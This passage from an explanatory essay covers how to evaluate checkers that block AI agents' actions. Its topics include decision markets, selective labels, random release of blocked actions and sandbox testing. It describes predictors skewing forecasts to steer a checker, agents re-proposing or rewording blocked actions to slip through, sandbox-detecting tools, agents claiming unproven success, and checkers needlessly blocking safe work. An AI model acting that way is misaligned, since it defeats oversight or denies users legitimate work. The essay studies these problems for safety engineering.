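*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proves that a decision market can be strictly proper if and only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen whatever the forecasts are.

The proof that full support is necessary also applies to a checker. Suppose two predictors agree about everything except one action, which the checker is certain to reject. One believes that the action has a 40% chance of doing harm, and the other believes 90%. Since the action won't run, their disagreement can't affect the expected score of any report. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, but it can't be honest for both.

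The 2014 paper finds a small exception for a single expert. A decision rule may rule out an option after certain isolated forecasts, such as a harm probability of exactly 1, but not for a whole range of forecasts, as a threshold does.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the decision maker can restore the incentive to report honestly by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the option that produced it. Suppose the checker runs a random 1% of the actions reported above 0.10, and the operator multiplies the loss on those by 100. For an action with a true probability of 0.05, a report of 0.2 now has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 × 0.07, or 0.07. The honest report has a lower expected loss, 0.0475, so the predictor no longer gains from the false one. As in inverse propensity weighting, the weight cancels the chance of running, so the expected loss is the same as if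 every action ran.

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will concentrate on those. They will prepare evenly only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be marked.

The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that looks bad. Scores also become extreme. With a weight of 100, a report of 0.2 followed by harm gives the predictor a penalty of 64, and the 2011 paper shows that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) doubts that people could commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or that they would know the exact probabilities.

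According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance. They only have to trust that the rule has full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that even a deterministic rule can be strictly proper if several people report simultaneously. None of them knows what the others will say, so each must allow that any option could be chosen. A checker could combine several predictors in this way, but the argument fails for a command to erase a disk if each predictor is sure that the others will get it blocked.

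### Asking only for a recommendation

Chen, Kash and colleagues suggest that the decision maker can avoid randomising by asking a single expert only which option to choose and paying the expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then wants what the decision maker wants, and the decision maker can always follow the advice.

The operator in the last section gains $50 from a harmless action and loses $1,000 from a harmful one. A predictor with a 1% share gains 50 cents or loses $10, and it gets nothing for a rejection. It does best by recommending an action only if the probability of harm is below 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8%, which is also the best policy for the operator.

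*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that a payment scheme that rewards the right recommendation can also strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended option, but not about other features of its outcomes, such as the probability of a particular result. If the scheme also rewarded accuracy about those features, the expert would favour predictable options. In one of the paper's examples, the best option leads to several equally likely outcomes and another option always leads to the same bad outcome. With four equally likely outcomes, a quadratic accuracy score would pay an honest expert 0.25 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

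Boeken and colleagues show that an accuracy bonus is safe if the options' expected values always differ by at least a known minimum and the bonus is too small to outweigh that difference. An operator deciding whether to run an action can't count on such a minimum, because running the action and rejecting it have the same expected value when the probability of harm is 4.8%.

An operator validating a checker learns little from recommendations. A recommendation to reject shows only that the predictor's estimate of the harm probability is above 4.8%, so the operator would have no estimate of H for the 500 rejections beyond that minimum.

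The operator also has to price every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could affect the decision maker's ability to report honestly. Unnoticed harm causes a similar problem, because the operator will record the action as harmless and pay the 50 cents.

### Predictors in competition

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and rewards each with its score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers the decision towards a more predictable outcome, all the scores rise equally and the gain cancels out.

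Hudson pairs this with an "optimistic" decision rule, which uses the most favourable prediction for each option. Under this rule, our checker rejects an action only if both predictors report more than 0.10. Suppose both know the true probabilities.

If the true probability is 0.05 and both predictors report 0.2, the checker blocks the action and both score zero. Either could gain by switching to 0.05. The action would then run, and the honest predictor would have an expected loss of 0.0475 against the other's 0.07, a net gain of 0.0225. If the true probability is 0.3 and both report 0.09, the action runs and they tie. Either could gain 0.044 by switching to 0.3, because the other's low report would still be enough for the action to run. Neither case is an equilibrium, a situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision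 maker gets the best option and an honest forecast for it.

The incentive to be honest is weaker for rejected actions. If the true probability of harm is 0.3, one predictor could report 0.2 and the other 0.5, and neither would gain by changing its report. Hudson points out that competition still limits how false these reports can be. If one predictor reported 0.9, the other could report 0.1 to get the action run, and would outscore it by 0.32 on average. In theory, that threat keeps the first predictor from exaggerating, but carrying it out means running an action with a 30% chance of harm.

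Hudson considers a stricter rule, under which the decision maker chooses an option the predictors disagree about whenever there is one. This makes honest prediction the single best strategy for every option, and in equilibrium the decision maker still chooses the best option. But the rule only works if every predictor knows the exact truth. With even slight errors, the choice has nothing to do with what the decision maker wants. A safety checker following this rule would run dangerous actions because its predictors disagreed about how dangerous they were.

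*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets with random choice to learning agents. Hudson has tested the competitive approach on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted results. Hudson deliberately trained the predictors through the decision, so that training rewarded any change in a prediction that led to an easier choice.

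With ordinary scoring, the predictors became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, while the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising. An operator who looked only at executed actions would have preferred the predictors with ordinary scoring.

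This is encouraging, but the environment is a toy one, and the theory assumes all predictors have the same information. Competition also rewards a predictor only for beating its rivals. Two copies of a world model that share a mistaken belief about database deletions would tie, even if both reported it honestly.

### Which predictors have this incentive

A predictor that an operator fits once to a fixed log has no such incentive. Suppose the log contains a harmless action to which the model gives a harm probability of 0.05. Changing that prediction to 0.2 during training doesn't remove the action from the log. It just raises the loss from 0.0025 to 0.04. For a rejected action, the log has no outcome, so changing the prediction from 0.2 to 0.9 has no direct effect on the loss. The model has no reason to misreport the risk, but nothing in the log corrects it if it is wrong. (Repeated retraining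 can still lead a checker to reject far too much, as the lending example showed, but it does so because data are missing.)

The incentive appears when something selects predictions for the scores they lead to after the checker has acted on them. Hudson's experiments did this directly. Hudson also lists ways in which it could happen without anyone intending it:

- The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
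- Developers may train many versions and keep those that score best in use, or market competition may do the same.
- A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can tell that its predictions affect what happens.
- Developers may build future models by some method that doesn't rely on gradient updates.

The second of these requires no sophistication in the model. Suppose an operator tries two checkers on the same 1,000 proposals, of which 900 have a harm probability of 0.01 and 100 have a probability of 0.05. The first checker's model reports these probabilities accurately and all 1,000 actions run, with an average Brier loss of about 0.014. The second checker's model is just as accurate on the 900 but reports 0.2 for the other 100, so the checker blocks those, and the average loss on the 900 that run is about 0.010. If the operator keeps the checker with the lower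 loss, it will be the one that needlessly blocks 100 actions, even though neither model's predictions were designed to influence anything.

Hudson also took predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision and kept training them without rewarding their influence on it, which resembles training on historical data. The manipulation decreased, and it did so faster and further when Hudson trained them competitively on two differing predictions from the same model. Hudson suggests this may be because the decision maker then chose a wider range of actions.

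## Running some rejected actions to see what happens

An operator has to let a rejected action run to see what it would do. Sometimes an older or more lenient checker has already let it run, just as lenient judges release defendants whom others would jail.

### Borrowing outcomes from a lenient judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Judge A hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 120 fail to return for their hearing. Judge B also hears 1,000 cases but releases only 800 defendants, of whom 80 fail to return. A researcher wants to know whether a risk model would have beaten judge B while jailing the same number of people. The steps are:

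1. Take all 1,000 of judge A's cases, because A is the most lenient judge.
2. Set aside the 100 defendants whom A jailed.
3. Rank the 900 whom A released by the model's predicted risk.
4. Move the 100 with the highest predicted risk into the jailed group, which now has 200 people, as B's does.
5. Count the failures among the remaining 800 and divide by 1,000.

If 50 of the 100 people moved in step 4 failed to return, 70 failures remain, so the model's failure rate is 7%, compared with 8% for judge B. In general, the researcher moves N_A − rN people, where N is the number of cases the lenient judge hears, N_A is the number of people that judge releases, and r is the share of cases in which the rule under test would release the person.

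The researcher knows every outcome, because A released everyone the model ranked. Since the ranking includes only people A released, contraction can't evaluate a rule that releases more people than A did.

The method requires that the judges receive comparable cases, which random assignment ensures, and that they differ in strictness. It also requires the model to agree with judge A about the 100 people A jailed, because contraction measures a combined rule that jails everyone A would have jailed plus the 100 others the model rates riskiest. If the model on its own would have released 40 of the people A jailed, nobody knows how those 40 would have behaved, and they could raise the failure rate by up to 4 percentage points, which is more than the model's lead over judge B.

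Contraction also uses only the most lenient judge's cases, so its estimates can be imprecise. With 1,000 cases per judge, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 failures, so 70 failures against 80 is weak evidence of a real difference.

### What the bail data showed

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

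These are large effects, but contraction alone can't estimate them. A rule that jails 41.9% fewer people has to release many whom the judges jailed, and a rule that jails the same number but different people has to release some. Evaluating either rule requires an estimate of what those people would have done. The evidence from lenient judges makes such estimates more credible, but it can't cover defendants whom every judge jailed.

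Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge who seems to jail the wrong people may be trying to prevent violence in particular. Similarly, if the operator counts only damaged files as harm, a checker that also blocks privacy violations will appear to reject too much.

### Comparing two checkers

An operator could create the same kind of variation by running two checkers of different strictness. Suppose one rejects proposals scoring above 0.7, as in the running example, the other rejects those scoring above 0.8, and each handles 10,000 comparable proposals. Let T be the number of harms that would follow if all 10,000 ran.

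| Threshold | Rejected | Harms among accepted actions | Range for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 500 | 19 | 19 to 519 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 49 | 49 to 449 |

T is about the same for both sets of proposals, so it must lie in both ranges. If we ignore sampling error, T is between 49 and 449, and H = T − 19 is between 30 and 430. Using the looser checker has raised the lower bound by 30 and reduced the upper bound by 70.

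*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and formalizes this kind of reasoning. It treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the decision.

The operator can also compare the two checkers' mistakes without knowing T. If a checker rejects R proposals and lets m harmful ones run, it has rejected T − m harmful proposals, and so:

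needless rejections = R − (T − m) = R + m − T

That gives 519 − T for the stricter checker and 449 − T for the looser one. Whatever T is, the stricter checker makes 70 more needless rejections and prevents 30 more harms. If a harmless action is worth $50 and a harmful one costs $1,000, as before, the stricter checker loses $3,500 more in useful work and prevents $30,000 more in harm. The formula works even if the two checkers use different world models and disagree about which actions are dangerous.

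D'Amour reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed rigorous methods to replace the heuristics people use to evaluate decision systems under selective labels, and have applied these methods to a criminal justice case.

Extrapolating from the two checkers to no checker at all could underestimate H. Rejecting 100 fewer actions led to 30 more harms. At that rate, also allowing the remaining 400 would add another 120, for a total of 169 harms and an H of 150. But if H is really 200, 170 of those 400 actions would do harm, or 42.5%, compared with 30% of the actions scoring between 0.7 and 0.8.

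### Old versions and shared blind spots

Successive versions of a checker provide similar data without extra testing, but their cases are less likely to be comparable. The agent may have changed between versions, or people may have started giving it different tasks. The operator can check this to some extent. Both versions ran the actions that scored below 0.7, so if the cases are comparable, the harm rates for those actions should match. If the old version's log shows 40 harms among those actions and the new version's shows 19, the gap is nearly three times what chance would typically produce, and the operator shouldn't combine the logs.

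A better design is to have both checkers score every proposal and toss a coin each time to decide which decision counts. About half the actions they disagree on will then run. Assigning whole tasks to one checker or the other makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a rejection changes what the agent proposes next.

Neither design gives us outcomes for actions that both checkers reject. Two world models trained on similar data will probably both reject erasing a disk, so we won't find out whether they are right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail, whom even the most lenient judge can't release. The paper argues that we can't assume overlap (that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label) under selective labels, because the people deciding which cases get a label are trying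 to predict that label.

The paper proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts agree. For a checker, that would mean treating unanimous rejections as correct. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in such outcomes relies on unverifiable assumptions. It adds that for jailed defendants, researchers can compare a prediction only with the judge's decision.

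### When a better rule is provable

Sometimes an operator can show that a rule is wrong without knowing who selected the cases or why. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when a decision rule could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and at least as fair. They allow that whoever decided which outcomes were recorded may have used information missing from the data.

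One approach is to assume the existing rule was right wherever an outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. If another rule still does better, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose the current rule would reject 100 similar proposals, but people overrode the checker and ran 60 of them, and 2 did harm. The current rule looks best if the other 40 would all have done harm. Even then, rejecting all 100 would be a mistake in 58 cases and running them all would be a mistake in 42, so running them is more accurate whatever the other 40 would have done. If people had run only 40 and 2 had done harm, the same assumption about the other 60 would make rejecting all 100 a mistake in 38 cases and running them all a mistake in 62, so the operator couldn't prove that running them is more accurate.

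This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a needless rejection costs $50 and a harm costs $1,000, even the first set of data wouldn't justify running everything. Liu and colleagues' proof requires every kind of case in the data to have some recorded outcomes of both sorts, which is impossible for actions above a fixed threshold. Their method for estimating exact values instead of ranges also requires outcomes to be missing at random and a strict form of overlap to hold.

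### Releasing a random few

If no other checker has run the rejected actions, the operator can run some of them deliberately. Suppose H is 200 and the operator releases each of the 500 rejected actions with probability p = 5%. On average, 25 will run and 10 of those will do harm.

Let X be the number of harms. Each of the H harmful actions has an independent chance p of running, so X has a mean of pH and a variance of Hp(1 − p). The operator estimates H as X/p, which means counting each harm 20 times. Dividing by p divides the variance by p², which gives the formula used earlier:

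standard error = √(H(1 − p)/p) = √(200 × 0.95/0.05) ≈ 62

Part of this error comes from chance variation in how many actions run. The operator can remove that part by releasing exactly 25 actions, chosen at random, and multiplying 500 by the share of them that do harm. The standard error then falls to about 48.

| Share released | Actions run | Expected harms | Standard error, weighted estimate | Standard error, fixed number released |
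|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 2 | 141 | 109 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | 62 | 48 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | 42 | 33 |
| 25% | 125 | 50 | 24 | 19 |
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 14 | 11 |

More precise estimates require causing more harm. The weighted estimate's relative error, which is its standard error divided by H, is √((1 − p)/(pH)). When p is small, this is about 1/√(pH), where pH is the expected number of harms. With 10 harms, the relative error is about 31%. Halving it would take about 35 harms.

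A small experiment can still be very informative. If 10 of 25 released actions do harm, a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate among rejected actions runs from about 21% to 61%. H is then between roughly 106 and 307, instead of between 0 and 500, and the checker's recall is between 85% and 94%. The operator now knows that the checker is far better than chance and that many of its rejections are unnecessary.

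Deciding whether to keep a checker can take even fewer releases. At the prices above, running the rejected actions pays only if fewer than 4.8% of them are harmful. If the operator plans to release five and two do harm, that is strong evidence against running them all, because two or more harms would have only about a 2% chance at a harm rate of 4.8%. Five releases with two harms would cost about $1,850, compared with $9,250 for 25 releases with 10 harms.

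The operator can release different kinds of action at different rates. To decide whether to raise the threshold to 0.8, the operator only needs to release actions scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. To estimate H as precisely as possible for a given total cost, the release rate for each kind should be proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes divided by the square root of the average cost of a release. If two kinds are equally unpredictable but one costs 100 times as much to release, the operator should release the costlier kind a tenth as often.

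Releasing some rejected actions at random also prevents the retraining trap described earlier, gives rejected actions the nonzero chance of running that weighting requires, and restores the incentive to predict honestly.

An AI agent can spoil the experiment by proposing a blocked action again. If it proposes the same action 20 times and each attempt has a 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The operator should therefore make one random choice for each action within a task and apply it to every repeat. The agent could still get a second chance by rewording the action, so the operator also needs a way to recognise near-identical proposals.

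### Payments, loans and pilots

Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe let through a small random share of the charges that its fraud model would have blocked. Stripe weighted each released charge by the inverse of its chance of release. This chance was lower for charges with higher fraud scores, so the company learned most about borderline cases and let through less of the obvious fraud.

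*Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) uses unusual data that includes repayment outcomes for applicants a lender would normally have refused. It compares a model trained on all applicants with one trained only on those who met the lender's usual standard, and finds a minimal difference in accuracy.

That suggests missing outcomes don't always matter much. But when they trained models on only the safest applicants, the models were less accurate for everyone else. Testing those models on similarly safe applicants, as a lender normally would, could greatly overstate their accuracy. The harms a checker is supposed to prevent are concentrated in the proposals it rejects, so missing outcomes could matter even if it rejects only 5% of proposals.

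During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces ran a more drastic experiment, admitting one group of men to pilot training regardless of their scores on the tests normally used to select trainees. Thorndike (1949), in *Personnel Selection*, reports the results for 1,036 of these men. The correlation between their combined test score and success in training was 0.64. Among the 136 who would have met a strict cut-off, it was only 0.18.

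Anyone who looked only at those 136 would have concluded that the tests were nearly useless. One coordination test had a correlation of 0.40 in the whole group and −0.03 among the 136. The tests looked poor because selection had removed most of the men with low scores, whose failures showed that the tests worked.

Psychologists have a standard formula for correcting such correlations. If we assume that the scores followed a bell curve and the cut-off took the top 13%, the formula raises 0.18 to only about 0.39. The correction is in the right direction but too small, since the experiment showed that the tests were much better than 0.39 suggests.

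The Army could risk the experiment because most bad outcomes were limited. An instructor could remove a candidate who flew badly, which wasted some training, though trainees did sometimes crash. When a command is sent to a live server, there may be no one supervising who can step in.

### How much to release as evidence grows

These experiments measure a fixed rule, but an operator who keeps updating the checker also has to decide how long to continue releasing rejected actions. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, study this problem in a model where a learner accepts or rejects each item and finds out whether it was good only after accepting it, as a person has to taste an apple to know whether it is good.

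Suppose a learning algorithm would make at most M mistakes if it saw every answer. This requires that some rule within its reach gets every case right. The operator uses it to run a checker, and releases each rejected action with probability p. A needless rejection goes unnoticed until the operator happens to release a similar mistake, which takes about 1/p mistakes on average. Since the algorithm can be corrected at most M times, there will be at most about M/p needless rejections. If the checker rejects R actions in total, the releases will cause at most about pR harms. Ignoring the few harms that the algorithm itself lets through, the total number of mistakes is at most:

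M/p + pR

This is smallest when p = √(M/R), where it equals 2√(MR). If M is 20 and R is 500, the best release rate is 20%, which gives at most about 100 needless rejections and 100 harmful releases. With 50,000 rejections, a hundred times as many, the best rate falls to 2% and the limits rise only tenfold, to about 1,000 of each.

This also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a harm is 20 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best rate for 500 rejections falls from 20% to about 4.5%.

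*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) weighs the losses from learning against its future benefits. When the decision-maker ignores the differences between cases, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold and require more evidence of safety as labels accumulate.

Being lenient at first can be worth the initial loss. Suppose a new kind of action has a 50% chance of being always harmless and a 50% chance of doing harm 20% of the time. The average chance of harm is 10%, so running it once loses $55 on average at the prices above. But if the action will come up 100 times, the operator can run it until it first does harm and block it after that. If the action is always harmless, this earns $5,000. If not, it loses about $800 on average. The policy is therefore worth about $2,100 on average, even though the first run loses money on average. If the action will come up fewer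 than 16 times, the operator should block it from the start.

Another run becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. After 2 harms in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, so a few more runs might show that the action is worth allowing. After 200 harms in 2,000 runs, the rate is almost certainly between 8% and 12%, so another run would teach the operator almost nothing and would still lose money.

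An operator who permanently blocks any kind of action that causes one harm in its first 20 runs is being strictest when the evidence is weakest, which is the opposite of what Wei recommends. But even under the best policy, an operator will sometimes give up on a good option after an unlucky start, because the likely benefit of testing it further doesn't justify the risk.

Wei notes that the most common practice is to apply a threshold to a model's predictions and update the model using only the accepted cases. In experiments on synthetic and real data with a limited number of case types, Wei's policies consistently outperformed the alternatives without tuning. When every case is different, Wei uses a classifier to estimate the chance of success and resamples the data to measure the estimate's uncertainty. This second setting is closer to a checker's situation, but the classifier may be unreliable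 for the unfamiliar actions that most need testing.

### When a mistake can't be undone

Under all of these policies, the operator learns by making mistakes, which is acceptable only if the operator can recover from them. If each of 25 released actions has a 1% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, the chance of at least one such loss is 22%. For most operators, no improvement in the estimate of H would justify that risk.

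One solution is to release only actions whose worst possible outcome is tolerable. For example, the operator might release blocked payments only if they are for $100 or less, so that 25 releases could lose at most $2,500. On a server, the operator might release a deletion only after confirming that a backup can be restored.

A cap like this makes the releases less representative. Small fraudulent payments may be tests of whether a stolen card works, while large ones are attempts to empty an account. If half of the small payments turn out to be legitimate, the operator can't assume that half of the large ones are. Deletions with a backup are also less harmful than deletions without one.

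Another solution is to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances over time, because later successes can't offset a catastrophe.

Their first result is that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, an algorithm can do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. It asks about unfamiliar situations and relies on earlier answers for familiar ones.

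*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to settings where each action changes the situations that follow and some changes are permanent. Under similar assumptions, both the number of questions and the total shortfall compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps.

These guarantees are mathematical, and their assumption about similar situations is hard to meet in computer systems, where two deletion commands can differ by a single character and have very different consequences. The guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor needlessly forbids all deletions, the learner will too.

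The mentor's approvals create selective labels again for someone validating a checker. The rejected actions that run are the ones that looked safe to the mentor, so their harm rate can't be used to estimate the harm rate of the others.

Suppose the operator can cap the loss for 300 of the 500 rejected actions, and 90 of those would do harm. The other 200 could do permanent damage, and 110 of them would. Releasing 5% of the first group would run about 15 actions and give an estimate of around 90 harmful actions in that group, with a standard error of about 41. Even if the operator knew the exact number, the other 200 actions could add anything from 0 to 200. H would be between 90 and 290, and the checker's precision between 18% and 58%. All the remaining uncertainty would be about the actions that could do permanent damage, though the operator may be able to run some of them in a copy of the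 system.

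## Sandbox copies and human or model judgments in place of outcomes

An operator who can't risk running a rejected action on a live system can sometimes run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy that keeps any damage inside. The operator saves the machine's state, loads it into the copy, runs the action and records what changes. If no copy is possible, the operator can ask a person or another model whether the action would have done harm. The answer is a judged label, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the checker's prediction.

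### Running every command before deciding

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a checker that runs every shell command a coding agent proposes before deciding whether to allow it. Caper first takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. It then runs the command, traces what the command does and withholds the output from the agent. Software condenses the trace into a short report of the files changed, secrets read and network connections attempted. A language model reads the report and the user's request, then decides. If it allows the command, the agent continues from the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

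Caper therefore has outcomes for the commands it rejects as well as the ones it accepts. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

The outcome matters because the text of a command may not show what it will do. Programmers use "make clean && make" to delete a project's temporary build files and rebuild the project. A file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, and in one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the command deletes the source code.

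They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Blocking the command in a safe twin is always a mistake, so the researchers could count needless rejections exactly. They also tried the same decision-making model without the report, and with effects that the model predicted from the command and the files it refers to:

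| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The version with predicted effects is the closest to a world-model checker. It prevented harm about as well as the version with observed effects (4 harmful tasks against 8, a difference that could be chance), but it blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins, while the version with observed effects blocked 1. An operator with only its log would have seen very little harm and could not have known that the 63 rejections were needless.

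These tasks are unusually hard for a checker that can't observe a command's effects, because nothing in the request or command distinguishes a dangerous task from its safe twin. Most harmless commands in ordinary work look harmless, so a deployed checker should block a much smaller share of them.

Someone still has to decide whether an observed effect is harmful. In one test, the user asked for a database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. If the user had asked to remove old tables, the same effect would have been fine.

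An operator who only wants to validate a checker can let it make decisions as usual, have it save a snapshot with each rejection, and run the rejected actions in copies overnight, rather than running every command first.

### Following both branches

Running only the blocked command in a sandbox copy isn't always enough to test the prediction that led to the block. In the SafePred case with sudo, the world model predicted what the agent would type at the password prompt, so the operator would have to let the agent continue working in the copy to test that prediction.

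The operator can also start two copies from the same snapshot, run the action in one, reject it in the other, and let the agent finish the task in both. This gives values for both Y_run and Y_reject, which is impossible for a patient or a defendant because nobody can copy a person (Holland's fundamental problem).

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) includes comparisons of this kind in a benchmark for agents that use tools over long conversations. At certain branch points, the benchmark tries alternative interventions. Its simulated environments record every tool call and change of state, so evaluators can check what an agent did instead of relying on what it claimed. Software checks, language models and, in unclear cases, people then classify the run as a safe completion, a correct refusal, an unsafe completion, an unnecessary refusal or indeterminate.

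The results suggest that sandbox copies may have to run for many turns. In one set of 16 unsafe runs, none became unsafe in the first four turns. Half had become unsafe by turn 11, and the last did at turn 19. An operator who stopped the copies after four turns would have recorded all 16 as safe.

Agents also behave partly at random, so a second run from the same snapshot may end differently. The older model GPT-4o failed in 23% of test configurations when Asif and colleagues ran each once, and in 42% when they ran each five times and counted any failure. If every configuration had the same 23% chance of failure, GPT-4o would have failed at least once in about 73% of them over five runs. The actual figure was lower, so some configurations are evidently much riskier than others, but a single run still misses many of the risky ones.

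This randomness matters less for estimating H than for judging a single rejection. Suppose each of the 500 rejected actions has a 40% chance of doing harm. If each were run once, the number that do harm would typically differ from the expected 200 by only about 11. But a single run of one particular action gives the operator very little information about its probability of harm, and even an estimate from 25 runs would typically be off by 10 percentage points.

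### Comparing guarded and unguarded runs

Running a task again from the beginning is simpler than branching in the middle, but the two runs may diverge before they reach the decision being studied. Dai and Wang (2026) used full runs in *AGENTGUARD* to test written rules for coding agents, which they derived from records of earlier failures. AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions rather than vetoing actions.

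The study used 100 tasks, each with one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without, always starting from a fresh copy of the same code. Three reviewers read all 600 records.

Without the rules, 207 of 300 runs included abnormal behaviour, such as changing unrelated files or claiming success without evidence. With the rules, 80 did. Completely successful runs rose from 65 to 105. The reviewers also judged what effect the rules had on each of the 300 runs that used them:

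| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented abnormal behaviour without losing legitimate work | 100 |
| Prevented abnormal behaviour but lost some legitimate work | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Lost legitimate work only | 25 |
| Caused new abnormal behaviour | 7 |

That makes 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. (One of the last seven runs also lost legitimate work.) The verdicts imply a net reduction of 122 abnormal runs, close to the actual difference of 127 between the two sets.

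The overall difference is stronger evidence than the verdict on any one run. Two runs of a task can differ by chance, so the reviewers had to judge whether the rules had caused the difference. They could also tell which runs had used the rules, because the added instructions appeared in the records. A reviewer who expected the rules to help might have given them too much credit.

The ratio of about four gains to one adverse effect probably wouldn't hold in ordinary work either, because every task contained a trap. On tasks without traps, the rules would have less to prevent, so the gains would shrink, but the agent might still abandon legitimate work.

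### What a copy leaves out

A sandbox copy can't show how outside services would respond unless it contacts them, and then it is no longer isolated. Caper switches off the network and records only that a command tried to connect. Wu and colleagues suggest sending this traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder reply. The operator would then learn, for example, that the agent tried to upload a customer list, but not whether the site would have accepted it or who would have downloaded it.

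Leaving the sandbox's network connection open would let commands cause real harm outside it. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets commands run and shows the agent the changes so that it can undo them. On the SABER benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. They point out that nobody can take back a password once a command has sent it.

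Other people are hard to copy too. BLINDSPOT has a language model play the user and adapt its requests to the agent's replies. As the agent, GPT-4o completed unsafe actions in 22% of runs with this adaptive user, but in 11% when the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies. An operator who replayed a recorded conversation in a sandbox copy could therefore miss a lot of harm. The simulated user is sometimes an attacker, so the difference may be smaller with ordinary users.

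Some harm appears only later. The Python upgrade that broke other services on the machine would have looked fine in a copy that ran for five minutes. A longer run would reveal the harm only if the copy included the affected services and put them to use. If the broken program prepares the monthly accounts, the operator would have to simulate the end of the month.

Programs may also behave differently in a sandbox copy. Some depend on the time or on chance, and Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could write a tool that detects the sandbox and delays its harmful actions.

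Suppose 400 of the 500 rejected actions affect only the machine they run on, and 150 of those cause harm when run in sandbox copies. The other 100 send messages, make payments or change outside systems, so the operator doesn't run them. H is then between 150 and 250, the checker's precision is between 30% and 50%, and its recall is between 89% and 93%. The operator has learned this without causing real harm. If some actions do damage only after their copies have stopped, the upper limit is too low. The lower limit holds if the 150 harms would also have happened outside the copies.

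### Testing predictions on recorded runs

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests world-model checkers in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit covers digital office work with rules about access and private information, and IS-Bench covers household tasks.

In one part of the study, seven models were tested on recorded runs. Each model saw a run's history up to a certain point and the agent's next proposed action, then predicted whether that action would break a safety rule and whether later actions would. The predictions covered up to six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. The correct answers came from the rest of each recording.

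Those answers exist because the tasks are simulated, so the agent can carry out risky actions with no checker to stop it and without hurting anybody.

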